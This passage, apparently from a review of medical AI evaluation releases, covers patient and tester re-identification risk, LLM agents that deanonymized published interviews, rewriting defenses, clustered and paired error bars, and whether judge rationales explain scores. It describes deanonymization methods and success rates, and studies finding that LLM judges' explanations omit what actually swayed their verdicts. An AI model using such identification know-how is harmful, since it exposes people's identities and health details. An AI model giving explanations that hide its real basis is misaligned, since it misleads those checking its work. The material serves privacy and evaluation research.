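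Synthea also assigns many characteristics independently, whereas real illnesses and treatments tend to occur together. Learning that a patient with diabetes takes metformin, a very common diabetes drug, rules out few people. A rare pair of illnesses may rule out more people than Synthea would predict. One of the largest drops in k came when the software revealed ethnicity, which Synthea records in unusual detail. Weatherhead and colleagues say they don't know whether these factors make their results too high or too low overall.

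The size of the reference population has a more predictable effect. If a combination of details fits four of 133,262 people and is equally common elsewhere, it fits about

4 × (6,700,000 ÷ 133,262) ≈ 200 people

in a population of 6.7 million. An attacker who knows only that the patient lives somewhere in a large state is therefore much worse off than one who knows which hospital treated them. For the patients with k = 1, this calculation is unreliable. A larger population might contain dozens of matches or none.

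A unique record does not by itself reveal who the patient is. In the attack the researchers describe, the attacker also needs a database to search for the patient and some information that distinguishes the target. The researchers know of no published case in which someone identified a patient from a clinical conversation with a language model, which they attribute to how new the practice is. The study is good evidence that removing the listed identifiers from each message is not enough, but its 64.6% figure is not the probability that a stranger could name a patient.

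A large k can also fail to protect a patient's diagnosis. If ten men in their sixties match a transcript and all ten have HIV, an attacker who knows that the target is one of them learns the diagnosis without identifying his record.

The value of k has no bearing on privacy when the patient is invented. A reader who singles out one of MedPI's few pregnancy patients by age and ethnicity learns only which transcripts belong to the same invented record, which the patient identifier already shows. Blurring MedPI's ages to raise k would make the data less useful without protecting anyone.

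The calculation does make sense for PatientSim, whose profiles come from hospital records. The relevant k is the number of matching patients in the population an attacker could search. Counting matches only among the 170 profiles would make nearly every patient unique. k doesn't matter for users who can look up the admission number in MIMIC, because they can find the record directly.

Annotations can add to the risk when readers combine them with the text. *Unlikely Storyteller* (2026), a study of medical advice written by language models, gives this as one reason for sharing its model outputs and labels only on request. The study used MedDialog-CN, a public set of de-identified online consultations. The researchers warn that a large volume of text plus annotations could make it easier to link a patient to other traces, a problem known as the mosaic effect. They don't measure this risk. Because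 the consultations are already public, withholding the outputs and labels protects only what those files add to the public text.

### Testers, clinicians and annotators

Even when the patients are invented, the testers' and graders' words may reveal where they work, what they specialize in or what has happened to them. HELPMed's participants typed their own messages and also answered questions about their education, English fluency and medical expertise. Publishing such answers alongside a transcript gives readers more quasi-identifiers to combine with it.

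The closest evidence on how easily someone could identify such people comes from outside medicine. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI at work. The interviewees were 1,000 members of the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. Anthropic had redacted some details.

Within weeks, Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, had linked six of the scientists' interviews to specific publications. Some were theses or dissertations, which have a single author. A paper with several authors may only narrow the search to that group. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, then tried to deanonymize 33 of the scientists' interviews. Their system named 11 people, and they judged nine of the names correct. Wen and Li (2026),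 in *AGENTDOXX*, report the largest attempt, which covered all 1,250 interviews and produced 43 matches (3.4%).

| Researchers | Interviews attempted | Matches accepted | How they checked the matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned published work | 6 | Compared each interview with the publication by hand |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 | Compared each interview with the person's academic profile by hand |
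| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 | Required the same person to come up in repeated runs |

None of the researchers had a list of the interviewees' real names, so all three counts depend on judgment or consistency. Lermen and colleagues state that nobody can fully verify the accuracy of their own result or Li's. When checking matches manually, Li rejected one of seven that the model had rated very likely, because the project still seemed to be under review.

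Wen and Li's figures show how misleading an unchecked count can be. Their first pass produced a high-confidence candidate for 124 interviews, nearly 10% of the total. But the model had found Anthropic's dataset in 60 of these cases and a business in three, so only 61 pointed to a named person. Another attempt at the 60 dataset cases found a person in 11, which left 72 interviews for repeated testing. Wen and Li accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs, at least twice with high confidence. Forty-two interviews passed, and a separate search added one more.

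When the researchers tried again, 30 of the 72 apparent identifications did not recur. Repetition removes lucky guesses, but a model can return the same wrong person every time. The 43 could therefore include errors, and the researchers could have missed people whom a stronger model would find.

Wen and Li created 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people so that they could measure accuracy against known answers. The five best model configurations named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. High-confidence answers from the six strongest configurations were correct 89% to 97% of the time. The people behind the interviews had all introduced themselves publicly on Reddit and linked to web pages about themselves, so these rates are not estimates for an ordinary tester or clinician. But they do suggest that an attacker could often tell a good match from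 a bad one without checking by hand.

People in some occupations were much easier to identify than others. On average, a configuration confidently and correctly identified about half of the professors but only 6% of the actors. Wen and Li attribute this to professors' distinctive, well-indexed public records. In a medical evaluation, a physician who publishes research would probably be easier to identify than a member of the public acting out an invented scenario.

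The risk of identifying someone from a transcript also depends on the type of conversation. Anthropic's interviewer opened by asking people about their work and followed up on the answers, and the scientists had to describe a recent research project. A clinician who comments only that a dose is too high reveals much less. Developers can reduce the risk by not asking for professional background in free text and by storing any background information they need in a separate file.

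### What identification could cost people

Some of Anthropic's interviewees criticized colleagues, doubted their own technical skills or described uses of AI that might break their employers' rules. Li points out that identification could damage their reputations and working relationships. A clinician who writes a blunt comment about a product their hospital uses could face similar trouble.

Wrong identifications can also do harm. In the tests on artificial interviews, when a model had come across the right person but didn't name them, it named someone else 81.6% of the time. If that happened with a medical transcript, an unrelated person could be linked to an illness or opinion that isn't theirs.

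Li told Anthropic about the problem one day after the release and suggested taking the dataset down, at least temporarily, and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published and had been advised not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Yet its interviewer had assured members of the general workforce that what they shared would not be "personally attributed to you". Anthropic clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by January 8, 2026.

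Someone who hears that assurance could reasonably expect to remain anonymous. Evaluation teams that plan to publish transcripts should tell testers and clinicians beforehand that readers may be able to identify them even after redaction. Consent solves only part of the problem, because participants can't consent for colleagues or relatives they mention.

### Rewriting transcripts and what it costs

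The standard way to clean a transcript is to run software that finds and masks names, places and dates. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, compared this with several ways of rewriting the text. They used 53 of Anthropic's interviews that they had linked to a specific person or a small group, such as a paper's coauthors. This criterion is looser than the one used for the 43 matches, so the two numbers don't conflict.

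AURA, the researchers' own method, looks for details in each interview that could help identify the speaker. It masks these details, has a language model write several sets of vaguer replacements, and selects the version that reveals the least. If two versions reveal equally little, it picks the one that keeps more useful content. The researchers then tested whether three models could identify the speaker in each cleaned interview.

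To measure usefulness, they paired facts about each speaker's background with facts about what the speaker said, then checked how many of the 4,758 pairs a reader could still recover. Researchers can use such pairs to study, for instance, whether experienced people use AI differently from beginners.

| Method | Speakers still identified, out of 53 | Useful pairings kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and similar identifiers (Presidio) | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
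| One rewrite with detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite with brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| An earlier method that rewrites repeatedly | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with risks assessed for each interview | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |
| Random word replacement with a mathematical privacy guarantee (DP-MLM), strictest setting tested | 0 | 0.0% |

The ranges in the middle column cover the three attacking models, and those for AURA also cover three versions of the method. Masking preserved almost everything but left about half or more of the speakers identifiable. Random word replacement protected everyone but destroyed the content. AURA removed most of the risk but lost about a quarter of the pairings. Most of the loss was background, and readers could still recover more than 96% of the facts about what people had said.

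AURA offers no guarantee against stronger models, and Li and colleagues recommend testing a release against several attackers before publishing it. Wen and Li did not test AURA, but their results support that caution. They tested defenses on 143 of their artificial interviews that at least one configuration had previously identified. After masking, at least one configuration still identified 85.3% of them. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75.1% to 34.2%, but some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors.

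Masking failed on both real and artificial interviews, which is fairly strong evidence against relying on it alone. The evidence for AURA is weaker, because the team that built the method tested it on 53 interviews, none of which was a medical consultation.

Medical transcripts are probably harder to rewrite, because the identifying details are often the ones a judge needs. Weatherhead and colleagues describe a hypothetical elderly patient with sepsis from a urinary infection, caused by a highly drug-resistant bacterium and treated with colistin, an antibiotic that doctors reserve for a few such cases. Those details could reduce the number of possible patients to very few. Changing "colistin" to "an antibiotic" would help protect the patient, but a judge could no longer tell whether the drug or dose was right. A false drug name would be worse, because the judge might penalize the model for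 an error it didn't make.

Rewriting a transcript can also make its published score inaccurate, since the judge scored the original text. A developer could check for this by running the same judge on both versions and publishing the differences. Human readers in AURA's evaluation considered 86.9% of the rewritten passages faithful to the original. That rate may be acceptable in a study of attitudes to AI, but in a consultation a single changed symptom can alter the diagnosis.

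When the testers are lay people, their exact wording may be the evidence. Bean and colleagues had two testers' messages as written, so they could show that the chatbot gave the two opposite advice on a possible brain hemorrhage. If a rewriting tool had rephrased one of the messages, a reader could no longer tell whether the model had been inconsistent or had responded to a different description.

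## What per-patient scores let others check

A developer who can't safely publish transcripts may still be able to publish the scores, with one row per conversation and a code for each patient. Those rows are much more useful than an average for each model.

Fajardo and colleagues report that GPT-5 averages between 60% and 70% in core clinical areas such as patient safety. A model could average 65% by scoring about 65% with every patient, or by scoring 90% with half of them and 40% with the other half. The second model would be more worrying, but a reader who has only the averages couldn't tell which was which, or whether a two-point lead over another model would hold with different patients.

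Most of these checks need a patient identifier that stays the same in every file. Without it, readers could not tell which of MedPI's 7,097 conversations involved the same patient.

### Repeated conversations with one patient

MedPI's developers aimed for three conversations between each model and each patient, because a model's replies vary. But a patient with a confusing history is likely to be difficult every time, so we learn less from three conversations with one patient than from one conversation with each of three. Medical researchers face the same problem when they sample patients from a few clinics. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains that in the extreme case, where everyone in a group is identical, there is no advantage in measuring more than one person.

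The standard correction is the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of conversations per patient, and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between patients rather than between repeated conversations with the same patient. A repeat conversation adds as much information as one with a new patient when ρ is 0, and none when ρ is 1. Dividing the total number of conversations by the design effect gives the number of independent conversations that would carry the same information.

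GPT-5 had 830 conversations with 366 patients, so m ≈ 2.27. If ρ = 0.5, the design effect is about 1.63, and

830 ÷ 1.63 ≈ 508 independent conversations.

Error bars that ignore the repeats would therefore be too narrow, and the correct ones would be about 28% wider.

The value of 0.5 is an assumption, and measurements from other fields vary widely. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) found values from 0.30 to 0.77 when AI agents repeated the tasks in GAIA, a test of general problem-solving. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found 0.59 to 0.95 for programming problems. At 0.30, GPT-5's conversations would be equivalent to about 601 independent ones, and at 0.95 to only about 377, barely more than the number of patients.

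Anyone with MedPI's individual scores can estimate ρ instead of guessing it. They need at least two runs for some patients, because a single run can't show whether a patient is difficult or the conversation happened to go badly. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per problem were enough for a usable estimate. Publishing only each patient's average across runs makes this calculation impossible.

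The simple formula also assumes that every patient has the same number of conversations. *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, the plan for a study of stroke patients, uses a version that allows for unequal numbers. If 232 of GPT-5's patients had three conversations and 134 had one, the total would still be 830, but this version would give about 451 independent conversations instead of 508.

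*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) introduced a more general method, clustered standard errors, to language model evaluation. A standard error measures how much an average would typically vary from one sample to another. The clustered version adds a term to the usual calculation to account for scores in the same group that tend to be high or low together. It doesn't require an assumed value of ρ, and it can handle groups of different sizes. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the usual one.

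Readers need to correct for clustering if they want to know how GPT-5 would do with new patients, but not if they care only about these 366, because differences between the patients are then part of what the test measures rather than a source of error. In Zhou and colleagues' data, treating all runs as independent made the error bars about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

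Patients may also resemble each other. If MedPI's 48 lupus patients have very similar records, they provide less information than 48 different cases would. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured an extreme example using school math problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of scores on 100 problems was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates. MedPI's files include the reason for each visit, so a reader can check how much scores vary between reasons. But nine reasons are too few to predict reliably how a model would do with a tenth.

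Published scores also help people plan new tests. Qiu used ten earlier systems' results on a set of programming tasks to predict how much a typical new system's score would vary under different ways of choosing tasks. Results from only three earlier systems worked nearly as well. A hospital could use MedPI's scores in the same way to estimate how many simulated patients it needs, although its own patients might vary more.

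A model can receive the same score on every run while behaving differently each time. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) had small models repeat clinical tasks, such as ordering a test, five times with identical inputs. In the least consistent setup, the model's orders varied between runs in all 43 tasks where it placed any. In 22 of those tasks, the orders differed materially, but the model received the same failing verdict every time. The researchers could see this only because they had kept the transcripts.

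### Comparing two models on the same patients

Two models' scores on the same patients are usually correlated, because some patients are harder for both. A reader who can match the scores by patient can remove this shared difficulty from the comparison.

For each patient, average each model's conversations and subtract one average from the other. The mean of these differences is the gap between the models. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two models' patient averages and r is the correlation between them, the variance of the differences is

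s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂

and the standard error of the gap is the square root of that variance divided by the number of patients. An unpaired comparison omits the last term.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, both standard deviations are 0.2 and the correlation is 0.6. With 366 patients:

- unpaired: √((0.04 + 0.04) ÷ 366) ≈ 0.0148
- paired: √((0.04 + 0.04 − 0.048) ÷ 366) ≈ 0.0094

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. A gap of 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points, would be within the margin of error in the unpaired comparison but clearly outside it in the paired one. An unpaired comparison would need about 915 patients per model to match the paired result.

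Publishing per-patient scores is simpler than following Miller's recommendation to publish the correlation for every pair of models. Nine models make 36 pairs, and MedPI has 105 dimensions, so developers would have to publish 3,780 correlations. With the scores, readers can calculate whichever correlations they need. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, provides paired and clustered methods for this kind of data.

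Repeated runs are especially valuable in paired comparisons. Zhou and colleagues calculated that even unlimited repetition would narrow the error bars on a typical single model's score by only 14%, because most of the uncertainty came from the choice of problems. Pairing removes much of that uncertainty, so the randomness of individual answers matters more. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that this randomness typically accounted for most of the remaining uncertainty. On a test of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison could detect a gap between two models only if it was at least about 11 percentage points. Pairing lowered this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well lowered it to 2 to 4.

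When researchers compare many models, some gaps will look significant by chance. In a simulation in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), comparing four equally good models produced at least one false finding 19% of the time. Among six real models, five of the 15 pairs seemed to differ, but only three still did after a correction for the number of comparisons. If all of MedPI's models were equally good, testing its 3,780 combinations at the usual 5% level would produce about 189 false findings.

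None of these error bars covers the judge's mistakes. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that the uncertainty from choosing a particular judge or prompt doesn't shrink as the number of test items grows.

### Conversations that are missing

MedGemma's 421 conversations are 62% short of the 1,098 planned for each model, while the other eight models are each about 24% short.

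These gaps can distort a comparison. Suppose half the patients are simple and half are complicated, and that MedGemma and GPT-5 both score 70 with the simple ones and 50 with the complicated ones. If GPT-5's conversations are split evenly between the two types, it averages 60. If MedGemma completed 300 conversations with simple patients and only 121 with complicated ones, it averages 64.3. MedGemma would seem better even though the two models did equally well with both types of patient.

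A reader with patient identifiers can correct this by averaging each model's scores for each patient, keeping only the patients tested with both models, and comparing the two averages patient by patient. In this example, the gap disappears. Fajardo and colleagues don't make this correction in their published averages. They average over conversations, so a patient with three conversations counts three times as much as a patient with one.

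How well the correction works depends on how many patients the models share. Fajardo and colleagues say there were between one and three conversations per patient. If that means every model had conversations with every patient, MedGemma had exactly one with at least 311 of them, and a comparison could use all 366. But MedGemma's 421 conversations could cover as few as 141 patients, at three each. With 141 shared patients, the paired standard error in the earlier example would rise from 0.0094 to about 0.0151, and the result would apply only to patients like those 141.

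Patient identifiers could also help explain why some conversations are missing. Eight models from five companies are missing almost the same number, which suggests a shared cause, such as a group of patients that the developers ran fewer than three times. If the same patients are short of conversations for all eight models, a shared cause becomes much more likely than eight separate sets of errors.

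*SlopBench* (2026), a test of repetitive AI writing, was missing only 1.15% of its outputs, but the gaps were concentrated in a few models and scenarios. It made such a check by recalculating the ranking with only the scenarios that all 18 models had completed. The top and bottom of the ranking stayed the same, but seven models in the middle changed position. MedPI lacks 28% of its planned conversations, so its ranking needs this check much more.

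Matching patients can't correct for conversations that may be missing because of what happened in them. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of test items that trigger a model's safety mechanisms. If MedGemma's conversations tended to fail when they were going badly, the surviving ones would make it look too good, even when models are compared on the same patients. To investigate this, a reader would need a list of failed attempts with the patient, model and error message for each. MedPI's release list doesn't include such a file. *SlopBench*'s developers plan to record failed calls in future runs.

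### Which subgroups are large enough

MedPI's demographic columns let readers compare groups of patients, but many of the groups are very small. Each patient belongs to only one racial or ethnic group, so pairing scores by patient doesn't help when comparing these groups. The margins below assume that patient averages on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Groups compared | Number of patients | Approximate 95% margin of error |
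|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 198 and 168 | ±4 points |
| Asian and Black patients | 245 and 38 | ±7 points |
| Asian and White patients | 245 and 21 | ±9 points |
| Hispanic and White patients | 22 and 21 | ±12 points |
| Pregnancy and all other visits | 6 and 360 | ±16 points |

Most of these comparisons could detect only large differences in how a model treats two groups, so finding no difference between Hispanic and White patients would be weak evidence that a model treats them equally. The data can support a comparison of women and men, or of two models' overall scores among the 245 Asian patients.

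The pregnancy figure is too optimistic. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual formulas tend to produce error bars that are much too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. With six patients, three for lifestyle advice and three for screening, reading the transcripts makes more sense than calculating an average. Running more conversations with the same six would show how consistently a model handles them, but not how it would handle other pregnant patients.

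Even a large difference between racial groups would need careful interpretation, because the groups contain different patients. If more of the White patients had lupus, a low score for that group might reflect the illness rather than their race. A reader can compare patients with the same reason for their visit, but this makes the groups even smaller. A better test of bias is to change only the race in each record, as Yang and colleagues did with published case reports.

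Small subgroups are also a privacy problem when the source records are real. If MedPI's six pregnancy patients were real, a reader who knew one of the women might be able to find her row. The diagnosis and demographic details beside her score could then reveal a lot about her, even though the score would not.

Leaving out the averages for small groups may not be enough to hide individual patients' scores. Suppose a developer publishes the average for 170 real patients and the average for the 169 who are not in a particular ethnic group. Anyone can multiply each average by its number of patients and subtract to find the remaining patient's exact score. Merging small categories before calculating any averages prevents this, but readers then can't study those groups separately.

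MedAgentBench, the test that Bellibatlu and colleagues used, draws on the de-identified records of only about 100 real patients, so nearly every subgroup is small. They did not republish the records, but their public transcripts include whatever patient data the system returned to the model. They argue that nobody could audit the model's behavior without that data.

### Checking the paper's own figures

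Outsiders can also use the files to check a paper for simple mistakes, such as MedPI's two incompatible ranges for conversation length. The 80th percentile is 14 messages in the summary table, but the 75th is about 17 in the appendix.

Even if one of the ranges comes from an earlier version of the dataset, such as the 7,010 conversations in Lumos AI's white paper, 87 extra conversations are too few to account for the difference. If at least 80% of the 7,010 had 14 messages or fewer, at least 79% of the 7,097 would too, even with 87 longer conversations added. The 75th percentile would still be no higher than 14.

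A reader can resolve the discrepancy by counting the messages in each transcript, sorting the counts from lowest to highest and checking positions 5,323 and 5,678, the 75th and 80th percentiles. The mistake, wherever it is, doesn't affect the models' scores. A reader could also use the counts to test whether judges favor longer conversations or whether some models end consultations too soon.

### Shared formats for individual results

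Reanalysis takes much longer when every developer arranges its files differently. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers should publish individual results in a standard form whenever this is legal and ethical. It presents OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 test items. OpenEval stores each item's original content separately from the exact input a model received. Each response's ID begins with its item's ID, so readers can match different models' answers to the same item. In a test like MedPI, the patient's ID could serve the same purpose.

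*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes another shared format, which the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from several institutions, launched in February 2026. Each evaluation has a main file that records who ran it, the model tested, the settings and the overall results. An optional second file holds the individual results, which can be single answers or multi-turn conversations. By May 2026, the project's database covered more than 22,000 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

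Batzner and colleagues used individual results to compare published scores with their own reruns of the same tests. In one test, the published run and the rerun used different examples, even though they followed the same instructions. In another, the published answers from one family of models were blank and scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. Both cases would have looked like ordinary differences in performance if only the averages had been available.

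Entries in a shared format can still be incomplete. Across the database's 31 sources of results, an average of 23% of entries included the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. The format also accepts entries without individual results. This makes old evaluations easier to include, but many entries may be no more useful for reanalysis than a table in a paper.

Simulated consultations also fit this format poorly. Batzner and colleagues say it only partly supports evaluations in which several models interact. A developer publishing a test like MedPI in this format would need to record the version and settings of every model, including the simulated patient and the judges, and give each patient a code that stays the same across all nine doctors.

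## What judge rationales can and cannot show

A reader can use a safety score of 1 to find a MedPI transcript worth checking, but can't tell from the score why the judge gave it. MedPI's release includes judge rationales, which should make the reason easier to find. How much a rationale can explain depends partly on whether the judge wrote it before or after choosing the score.

### How MedPI's judges reach a score

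Fajardo and colleagues split the judging into two steps. First, a model receives the full transcript, a description of one rubric category, and an instruction to simulate a committee whose members may disagree. It writes a short discussion that weighs the evidence for and against the doctor and points to key passages. Then a separate model, the scorer, rates each dimension in that category from 1 to 4. It receives the transcript, the dimension's definition and criteria, and the discussion, which it treats as if people had held it.

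In the category of treatment contraindications (reasons not to give a patient a treatment), one discussion covers three scores: whether the doctor spotted the contraindications, considered the patient's own risk factors, and respected legal restrictions and official drug warnings. Fifteen of the 29 categories apply to a treatment-advice conversation like Eleanor Rutherford's, so its 57 scores should come from 15 discussions. Every conversation should have 14 or 15 discussions, for a total of about 100,000 in the whole benchmark.

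A misreading in one discussion can lower several scores at once, so those scores aren't separate evidence against the doctor. The committee members' opinions aren't independent either, because one model writes them all.

Many other judges give the score before the reason. A language model produces its text in order, so a reason that follows the score can't have influenced that score. MedPI's discussion can influence the score because the scorer reads it. But the scorer also reads the transcript, and may base a score on something the discussion never mentions.

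MedPI's release list has a single entry for "judge rationales". The paper doesn't specify whether this means the discussions, text from the scorer, or both. A release of this kind should include:

- the discussion for each category
- the scorer's complete output for each dimension
- the prompts for both steps, with the full criteria
- a label on each text showing whether the judge wrote it before or after the score

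With these files, a reader could run the scorer again without the discussions and count how many scores change.

### What readers can look for

The most direct use of a rationale is to check whether the judge misread the transcript. Suppose a rationale includes the criticism that the doctor never asked Eleanor Rutherford what triggers her seizures, but the doctor asks about triggers in the fifth message. Any score that relied on this criticism is suspect.

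Software can do part of this work by searching the transcript for every passage the judge quotes. A person needs to check any quotation without an exact match, since the judge may have shortened it or made it up. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., May 2026), a scoping review of 134 studies, found reports of judges that misdescribed the answers they were grading or invented flaws in them, and of one that changed the problem it was supposed to check.

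Rationales can also expose an unclear criterion. All nine models in MedPI scored 20% or less on "limitation disclosure", which covers explaining a test's limits, such as the chance of a false positive. The models may have recommended tests without mentioning these limits. Another possibility is that some conversations had no test result to discuss, since every conversation is a first meeting. The paper describes no "not applicable" option for such cases. If the rationales show that judges gave them a 1, the low scores are more a problem with the rubric than with the models.

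The same question applies to MedPI's main finding, that models do badly at differential diagnosis (working out which conditions could explain the symptoms). The judge can score only what the model, acting as the doctor, tells the patient. A low score could mean that the model identified too few conditions, or that it identified enough but didn't list them to an anxious patient.

A reader has to sort the rationales by type to see which problems are common. The judge may have misread the transcript, made a wrong medical claim, misapplied a criterion or given no specific reason. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) has a workable rule for identifying rationales that give no specific reason. A rationale counts only if it identifies a specific, substantive strength or weakness, such as a factual error. General praise and remarks about formatting don't count. The rule was designed for comparing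 two answers, and the study applied it only where the judge had picked the right one, so a good result would be little evidence about the quality of rationales for wrong verdicts.

100,000 discussions are too many to read by hand, so developers may want a second model to check them. How well this works depends greatly on the question they ask it. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three judge models rated explanations of why a system had denied a request. They gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 when asked whether the reasons were correct. These ratings barely separated faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, scoring 0.54 to 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One of the judges reached 0.97 when asked a more concrete question, whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed.

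Those explanations weren't rationales for scores, but the lesson probably applies to such rationales too. Asking a checking model which message contains the question about triggers is likely to be more useful than asking it whether the rationale is correct.

### Whether the reasons explain the score

A rationale can describe the transcript accurately and still leave out what determined the score. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the basis for the score. They usually test this indirectly, by changing an irrelevant detail and checking whether the score changes and whether the explanation mentions that detail.

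In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose the better of two texts and give a reason. They attached false labels to the texts, such as dates of 1950 and 2025, and then swapped the labels. Swapping the dates on pairs of short stories changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first story by 71 percentage points, but none of its reasons mentioned the date. GPT-4o's choices between factual answers shifted by 30 points, and its reasons didn't mention the labels either.

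Mentioning a label wasn't good evidence that it had influenced the choice either. Qwen3-235B referred to the supposed author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on the factual questions, yet swapping that label moved its choices by only 3 points. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study that used the same measures, found that the judges' justifications never mentioned the labels that had shifted their verdicts.

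These judges were older models, and the prompt had them write the reason after the choice. MedPI's order might work better. Some evidence suggests that text written before a verdict affects it. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges became less consistent when researchers told them to decide without explaining first. But a consistent judge can still leave its real reasons out of its explanation.

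The closest test of MedPI's design comes from Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?* Five small open models compared pairs of summaries that had the same content in different words. The researchers labeled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of older software, and tried three ways of judging:

| Procedure | Verdicts that changed after the researchers corrected false labels | Explanations that favored a padded summary's extra length |
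|---|---|---|
| Verdict with a brief explanation | 76% to 85% | 30% to 55% |
| Assessment against four criteria, then a verdict | 76% to 82% | 48% to 70% |
| Notes with quotations first, then scores based only on those notes | 5% to 22% | 15% to 26% |

Going through the criteria gave the judges almost no protection against misleading labels and made them more susceptible to padding. But this isn't a clean test of reasoning before the verdict, because the printed prompt for that procedure puts the verdict before the explanation. The third procedure did much better. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals and studied only summaries, so the size of the improvement in medical conversations is uncertain.

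MedPI follows part of the third procedure, because its discussion comes before the scores and points to passages in the transcript. But the paper doesn't mention a requirement to quote those passages exactly, and the scorer can go beyond the discussion. The discussions are best read as one input to the scores. They are useful for finding mistakes but may not fully explain why a conversation got a 2.

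### Stable scores and expert agreement

Developers often run a judge several times to check whether its scores are stable. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) compared this stability with expert opinion, using 18 simulated counseling sessions in Japanese. Eight to ten of the 15 participating counseling experts rated each session, and four judge models scored every session three times. Both groups used five scales, each from 1 to 5.

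| Judge | Overall quality, compared with experts | Average distance from experts, all five scales |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +1.17 | 0.60 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +1.37 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5 | +1.53 | 1.04 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +1.93 | 1.21 |

Reliability between runs ranged from 0.33 to 0.96, depending on the judge and the rating scale. A reliability of 1 means that repeated runs rated the sessions identically. High reliability didn't guarantee agreement with the experts. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave one group of six sessions a perfect 5 for overall quality on all three runs, while the experts' average was 3.25, and another run would not have revealed this disagreement.

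The judges' reasons may help explain the gap. They often praised a respectful tone, an orderly structure and quick progress toward a plan in sessions that the experts criticized for shallow emotional reflection. Given the evidence on faithfulness, it is only a hypothesis that these qualities drove the scores, but a developer can test it by changing the tone and leaving the content alone.

After the judges scored each session, Kiuchi and colleagues also asked them how to improve it. In this advice, the judges put more emphasis on deeper reflection. Kiuchi and colleagues kept the advice separate from the reasons given with the scores, and a public release should too. Otherwise, readers could mistake the advice for the basis of the score.

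The experts often disagreed. The reliability of a single expert was only 0.20 to 0.26 on four scales and 0.03 on the fifth, so the panel's average is a better standard than any one member's ratings but far from perfect. With only 18 sessions, the exact gaps could also differ elsewhere. Still, all four judges rated overall quality higher than the panel did for every type of simulated counselor tested.

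The choice of judge can decide which model ranks first. In *Roleplaying with Structure*, Vu, Tan and colleagues (2025) had seven models generate therapy conversations and four judges score the therapist's skill out of 18. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked Google's Gemma first, DeepSeek-V3 ranked Nvidia's Nemotron first, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both ranked Cohere's Command first. Each winner led by less than a quarter of a point, so a reader who saw only one judge's scores could easily have mistaken that judge's preference for a real difference between the models.

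Two psychotherapists rated a sample of 35 conversations, five from each model. Their average scores for each model ranged from 11.3 to 15.3, while the judges' averages for the same conversations were all between 15.8 and 16.8. The judges ranked Nemotron second, while the therapists ranked it sixth. Five conversations per model are too few to rank the models reliably, but the judges distinguished much less between good and bad therapy than the therapists did.

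Judges appear to do better in the medical studies in Li and colleagues' review. In 13 studies, they agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. But some of these figures overstate the agreement. One judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. Also, when experts pass nearly every answer, even a judge that passes everything will have high raw agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, so that 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. In one study, 80% raw agreement corresponded to a kappa of 0.59.

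None of these figures can replace a test of MedPI's own judges. Fajardo and colleagues describe how experts could score a sample of conversations, but report no results. The Gemini 2.5 judges also scored Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and MedGemma. The paper acknowledges that this could introduce bias and that the team didn't test other judges, prompts or random seeds. OpenAI's models still had the highest scores in every area except communication, so any bias toward Google's models wasn't enough to put them first in those areas, though it could have narrowed the gap.

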